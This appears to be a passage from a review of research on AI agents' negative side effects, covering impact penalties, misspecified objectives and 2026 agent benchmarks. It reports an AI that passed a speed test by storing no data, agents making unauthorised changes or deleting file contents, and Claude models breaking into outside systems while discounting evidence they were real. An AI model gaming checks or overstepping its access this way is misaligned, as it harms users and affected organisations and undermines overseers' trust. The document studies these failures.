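Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds to test whether an agent would trap a crate, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone. Attainable utility preservation passed all five when the agent had a perfect model of the world, and four when it had to learn without one. Relative reachability passed three, and an ordinary learning agent passed two. Much of attainable utility preservation's advantage over relative reachability came from its baseline and from counting gains as well as losses, and Turner and colleagues expected relative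 reachability to pass all five with the same choices. Attainable utility preservation worked with as few as five random auxiliary rewards, which supports the idea that losing the ability to reach one goal usually means losing others.

Krakovna and colleagues set the weight on the future-tasks reward, the counterpart of λ, without using any information about side effects. They chose the highest value that still let the agent do its task. With the exact version of the reward, the agent caused no side effects in the three worlds where that version could run, and with a baseline it also left the sushi alone. The exact version ran out of memory in the largest world, a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. There, an agent using a neural-network approximation averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

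### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) tests agents in a less tidy setting by turning Conway's Game of Life into a game for a moving agent. Each grid cell is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. Green patterns don't affect its reward, but a hidden score measures how far they end up from where they would have been without the agent.

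Wainwright and Eckersley tried penalizing agents for every cell that differed from its starting state. When the penalty was large, agents tended to do nothing. In levels with spawners, which create new cells at random, the penalty encouraged agents to destroy the spawners, much like the agent that takes away the sushi.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to obtain this reward, then trained on its real task with the penalty, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without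 a penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

It's surprising that one more or less arbitrary number helped at all, and even more surprising that the agent sometimes did its task better. But in the second and third tasks, a simple penalty for differing from the starting state reduced side effects more, although it also lowered the reward. With that penalty, the agent usually earned nothing in the task with spawners. The main tests used the same levels the agents had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. Raising the final λ well above 0.5 made the agent stop moving. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than using one, and Turner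 and colleagues could not explain why.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. In one text adventure, the rate of ethical violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 percent, while the reward stayed similar. This version relies on ethical judgements, because its baseline is the available action with the fewest violations and its penalty comes from five other language models that rate actions for qualities such as harm and honesty.

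### Good changes and unsafe defaults

SafeLife counts any disturbance of a green pattern as damage, so those tests can't show how an agent would treat changes that people welcome or don't mind. Lindner and colleagues argue that a penalty needs some notion of value to distinguish such changes from harmful ones. They imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more of a harmless waste, such as oxygen. Changing λ doesn't help, because the system shuts the plant down if λ is high and still chooses the toxic reaction if λ is low. The penalty would also discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do so.

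Relative reachability has the same weakness in the four-state example. If a dry leaf takes the place of the vase, crushing the leaf also makes two of the four states unreachable and incurs the same penalty of 0.5λ. Two possible remedies both rely on knowledge of what people value. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, which the agent could learn from human feedback. Designers can also choose auxiliary rewards that reflect what they care about.

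Doing nothing isn't always a safe default. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, therefore doesn't penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A designer could use "keep following the road" as the baseline instead, but choosing that baseline requires knowledge of driving.

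In a chaotic world, almost any action eventually changes the weather. An agent that predicts this well will calculate a huge impact for everything it does. Lindner and colleagues warn that it may then do nothing at almost any λ, and that a λ low enough to let it act may also allow serious harm. Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does its task, but the agent may go directly from useless to dangerous.

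A coarser description of the world helps only if it keeps the right features. Naiff and Goel cite an example in which an agent's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, this shift would count as a far larger impact than killing everyone on Earth.

### Reading preferences from the room

One reply is that the agent can learn some of what people value from its surroundings. In 2019 Shah and colleagues proposed inferring people's preferences from the state in which they left the environment. If a busy room contains intact vases, people must have been walking around them, so the agent should too. This could let the agent distinguish the vase from the dry leaf, since nobody goes out of their way to protect leaves.

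The method needs the world described as a set of features, and Turner and colleagues point out that it assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. It also uses the starting state as its reference, so Krakovna and colleagues would expect it to interfere in a changing world, as in the sushi restaurant example. An intact object is weak evidence that people want it intact if nobody has had a chance to break it, which could be a problem with anything new.

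Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high impact score could prompt the agent to ask people for feedback instead of lowering its reward. An agent that asked only about large changes might need far fewer answers than the hundreds in the feedback experiments, and it could ask about damage that nobody had foreseen.

The penalty could limit a change only if it registered that change. If the robot's states in the invented example don't include the vase, only two states remain, robot left and robot right. The robot can still reach both after breaking the vase, so the penalty is zero at any λ. Feedback has the same limit when a robot can't tell rug from tile.

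With an impact measure, nobody has to tell the robot that the vase matters or foresee that the robot might break it. Someone still has to provide a state representation that includes the vase, a way to predict or learn what breaking it rules out, a sensible baseline and a workable λ. That is probably easier than listing every kind of damage if the robot works in a quiet room. But for a car in traffic or a chemical plant, choosing the baseline and the features requires much of the knowledge about good and bad outcomes that the measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

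## Missing knowledge, wrong objectives and failure to use what is known

Feedback and impact penalties both work by changing what an agent tries to achieve, so missing knowledge may not be the cause of its side effects. For example, the simulated car that splashed pedestrians already had pedestrians in its model and lacked only a penalty for splashing them.

### Seagulls and puddles

Saisubramanian and colleagues reply in their survey that not every side effect reveals a value alignment problem, meaning a mismatch between a system's objective and what people value. Their example is the self-driving cars that stopped for seagulls in Boston. The cars had the right objective and lacked only the knowledge that they could edge forward, which developers later added. The researchers also argue that there is no such mismatch if a side effect is unavoidable and a user who learns about it accepts the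 system anyway.

The seagull repair is good evidence that missing knowledge caused that failure, because the car's knowledge changed while its aim stayed the same. But it's an odd case to build on, because the harm was that the car stopped, whereas most of the methods in the survey deal with damage that doesn't stop the system from completing its task. The argument from users' acceptance of side effects is weaker, because a user who puts up with some splashing may still want the car to choose the road with the fewest people on it, and a car that minimises only travel time won't do that.

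Lindner and colleagues study only the side effects that would still occur if an oracle found the optimal policy for the given reward. The splash is one of these, since a perfect planner rewarded only for speed would still drive through the puddle. The seagull delay probably isn't, because a perfect planner would discover that the birds move. They leave out side effects that result from the learning algorithm to limit the scope of their paper, and don't claim that every side effect comes from the reward.

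They also split the reward into a task part and an environment part, which covers how the agent should behave whatever its task is. Designers are more likely to get the environment part wrong because they can't list everything that should stay unchanged. This difficulty is related to the frame problem in classical AI. On this view, the agent has a wrong objective because the designer's knowledge is incomplete.

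Much of the disagreement is therefore about whose knowledge is incomplete, and whether a missing penalty counts as missing knowledge. The survey attributes side effects to both the agent's model and its objective function. The distinction between the two still matters when fixing the system, because better predictions would get the car past the seagulls but wouldn't stop it from splashing pedestrians.

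### What happens to the things an objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a case where the harm comes from the objective alone. In its mathematical model, resources are limited and the agent's reward covers only some of the attributes of the world that a person values. The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such incomplete reward indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

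In an invented example, a town has ten units of resources to divide between making travel fast, a, and keeping pedestrians dry, b. The residents' utility is ln a + ln b, but the agent's reward depends only on a.

| Fast travel (a) | Dry pedestrians (b) | Residents' utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.3 |
| 9.9999 | 0.0001 | −6.9 |

The agent's reward rises in every row, while utility falls without limit. But if utility were √a + √b instead, the loss would be bounded. The agent could do no worse than move everything to travel, which would give a utility of about 3.2, compared with a best possible 4.5.

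The example also illustrates Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working well once people use it as a target. Suppose the town starts with one unit on travel, five on pedestrians and four unused. As the agent puts the spare units into travel, utility rises from 1.6 to 3.2, and the reward looks like a good measure of what residents want. Once the spare units run out, the agent can improve travel further only by taking units from pedestrians.

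The agent needs no false belief for any of this to happen, and a more capable agent would reach the bad outcome sooner. This is a serious objection to treating side effects purely as a problem of the agent's knowledge of the world. But the result concerns indefinite optimisation, and a robot vacuum that cleans one floor and stops does not optimise indefinitely.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two changes can improve outcomes: letting the reward refer to the full state of the world, and letting the person update the reward over time. These correspond roughly to impact penalties and feedback, respectively. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* lists their paper among works on another option, limiting how hard the agent optimises.

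### Requirement gaps and model gaps

A distinction from software engineering helps sort the cases. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a program can pass its tests and still behave unacceptably. A requirement gap is a difference between what people want and the written requirements. A model gap is a difference between the real world and the conditions the tests assume.

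In one of their examples, an AI system had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. It achieved about six times the throughput by not saving the data at all. The test values were predictable, so the program could regenerate them when asked. The requirements didn't state that the store must keep whatever its users supply (a requirement gap), and real data isn't predictable (a model gap). Fixing one gap would not have fixed the other.

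The first three cases below come from Krentsel and colleagues, and the other three apply their definitions to examples from the side-effects literature.

| Case | Requirement gap | Model gap |
|---|---|---|
| Key-value store that saves nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Load balancer that improves its score by giving some components no work | Yes | No |
| Crash-safety proof that wrongly assumes how a storage device writes data | No | Yes |
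| Car that splashes pedestrians | Yes | No |
| Car that stops for seagulls | No | Yes |
| Robot that can't detect a rug and has no penalty for dirtying it | Yes | Yes |

The fit is imperfect because "model" here means the assumptions behind a test, not the agent's own picture of the world. Still, the table suggests neither side of the dispute can be right about every case.

To find out which kind is more common, researchers would need to test two repairs on each of a large set of real incidents. One repair would give the system accurate information about the consequences of its actions without changing its objective. The other would correct the objective without adding information. Counting how often each repair removes the damage would answer the question far better than definitions can. The seagull case is the closest the survey comes to such a test, but it covers only one of the repairs.

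### Knowing a risk and avoiding it

The robots in the older experiments had little information beyond what designers and users had given them. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, so they often already have the relevant knowledge. Researchers can therefore test whether having that knowledge is enough to avoid negative side effects.

In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) began with 328 records of language-model agents taking risky actions with simulated tools, such as deleting files from a nearly full disk without checking whether the files were important. They turned each record into three tests and gave the tests to nine models.

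| Test | What the model had to do | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Recognise the risk in a short, abstract description | Over 98% |
| Identification | Recognise it in the full record of actions | 60–88% |
| Execution | Take over just before the risky step and act safely | 5–26% |

The drop is striking, but the first two tests were easier to pass. Every record was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have passed both. To pass the execution test, a model needed the highest safety score from another language model. The nine models tested are also old by now, with the newest dating from early 2025. The more capable ones were no better at acting safely on the risks they recognized.

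An experiment by Tang and colleagues gives better evidence that the models already had the knowledge. They added a checker that ran on the same underlying model as the agent, restated the situation in abstract terms and could reject a proposed action. Averaged over eight models, the execution pass rate was 14 percent with no help, 45 percent with safety guidelines in the prompt and 69 percent with the checker. Since the agent and the checker shared a model, much of the improvement must have come from using knowledge that model already had.

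### Three benchmarks from 2026

Later benchmarks use newer models and measure damage alongside task success. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, a user asks the agent to reply to a client's complaint. Four of the eleven models tested also added an unrequested comment to a linked internal ticket.

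The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of 2,211 runs. The rate was 38.8 percent on ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward an email when two emails fit the description, and 8.4 percent on the rest. All the models were given the relevant emails, events and tickets. On the ambiguous requests, they lacked only knowledge of what the user intended, and they were instructed to ask about it.

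The models tested on SABench may often have failed to notice that a request was ambiguous. They acted without asking in 76.1 percent of ambiguous runs when the possible targets were part of a connected structure, such as an email thread or a recurring meeting, but in only 10.6 percent when the targets were largely independent. The results don't show whether a model overlooked an ambiguity or saw it and guessed.

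One of SABench's headline figures is that 12.8 percent of runs that met the user's goal included an unauthorised change. But the benchmark sets no goal for ambiguous requests, so it counts all of those runs as successful. Excluding them lowers the figure to 4.1 percent. The benchmark also measures whether changes were authorised, not whether they were harmful, and people disagree about what is authorised. Three annotators judged 106 possible changes and reached no clear majority on 28. Their majority judgement matched the benchmark on 72 of the other 78.

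*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents UnderspecBench, which is closer to a controlled experiment on missing information. It has 69 families of software operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository. Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, which vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared or production system. Everything else stays the same across the 2,208 prompts, so differences in behaviour come from the wording.

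Agents acted on the wrong object mainly because the target was vague, which supports the view that missing knowledge causes damage. But they were barely less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake could spread to other people's systems, so they also made little use of information they had. Depending on the configuration, agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which they acted. These rates come from deliberately vague prompts, with only one version in 32 fully explicit, and from agents running without the confirmation steps that a user might have switched on.

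In *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), four coding agents completed 95 percent of the tasks on average, but only 37 percent of tasks ended in success without the specific harm the benchmark was designed to detect. In one example, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same content twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying the source file.

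These rates don't show how often agents cause harm in everyday use, because Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite ordinary tasks, up to five times each, until an agent completed the task and caused harm. From the 1,046 resulting candidates, they kept the 150 that scored highest for quality. Human reviewers judged 84 percent of a sample of 25 to be valid, so some of the measured harm may not be real. However, each task checks for only one kind of damage, so any other kind would be missed.

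In the benchmark, stronger models also fell into traps found with weaker ones, and the tests of task success did not detect the damage. Developers have since released newer models, so the figures may be out of date even for these tasks. The benchmark does not establish whether the agents could have predicted that a user would object to losing the file.

### What interventions changed

*Task Success Is Not Enough* also reports testing two prompt changes on 115 of the harder tasks. One told the agent to stop and ask before changing anything the user hadn't named or sending anything outside the organisation.

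| Model | Unauthorised changes, before and after | Goal met, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% → 5.2% | 95.7% → 79.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% → 12.2% | 93.9% → 80.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% → 7.0% | 97.4% → 84.3% |

The instruction gave the models no new facts about the mailbox or the user, so the improvement came from changing when they acted. Task success may fall less in practice, because the test ended when an agent asked a question, whereas a real user could answer and let it continue. The other intervention, having the agent list its intended actions first, lowered task success less but clearly reduced unauthorised changes only for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

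Training can teach a model to ask for confirmation, but the habit may not carry over to new tools. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, labelled each tool by whether it only reads information, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible. They used these labels to generate and check training examples for small language models. In 498 office tasks, a model with four billion parameters took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation before training on such examples and none afterwards.

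On shopping tools it had never seen, however, the model did worse after training. The original model made 7 unconfirmed purchases, cancellations or refunds in 547 tasks, and the first trained versions made between 24 and 37. They seem to have learned to ask before using particular tools without learning the general rule, even though the prompt stated it. Kovalenko and Redchych then added the labels to the tool descriptions so the model could read which actions were irreversible, but the count fell only from 24 to 19, a difference that could be due to chance. None of the trained versions learned to ask which of two people with the same first name the user meant, because the training examples never showed that situation.

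These models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the numbers may not apply to larger agents. But they show that a correct description of a tool in the prompt can have little effect on how a model uses that tool.

### False information and discounted evidence

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. They therefore started with false information, which fits the survey's thesis well. Anthropic's first account, in July, described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures. Working from that account, Krentsel and colleagues classed the false assumption of isolation as a model gap, and the lack of any rule to stop when the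 surroundings did not match the instructions as a requirement gap.

Anthropic's later analysis found that false information was only part of the explanation. One model kept reasoning that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers reran it from points in the original record and gave it clearer evidence, its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to interpret them as coming from a real system. The model could evaluate the evidence correctly, but did so much less reliably in the middle of the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and identifies recklessness in pursuing the task as a second problem.

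Another model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Missing information therefore explains more of this incident, although the model almost never questioned its assumption.

Both cases are unusual. The tests ran without the models' usual safeguards, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident of similar severity. Two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often in a simulation of the most serious incident, but still at rates Anthropic considers concerning.

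To find out how often agents cause damage despite having the relevant knowledge, researchers would need to run current models on ordinary tasks not chosen for causing trouble. After each damaging run, they could ask a fresh copy of the model what the action would do and whether the user would object. They could then repeat the task twice, once with the missing fact added and once with only a reminder to check before acting. If the fresh copy answers incorrectly and adding the fact prevents the damage, the agent lacked the knowledge. If the fresh copy answers correctly and the reminder prevents the damage, the agent failed to use what it knew. The test would also need similar tasks in which the same action is harmless, to catch models that call everything risky.
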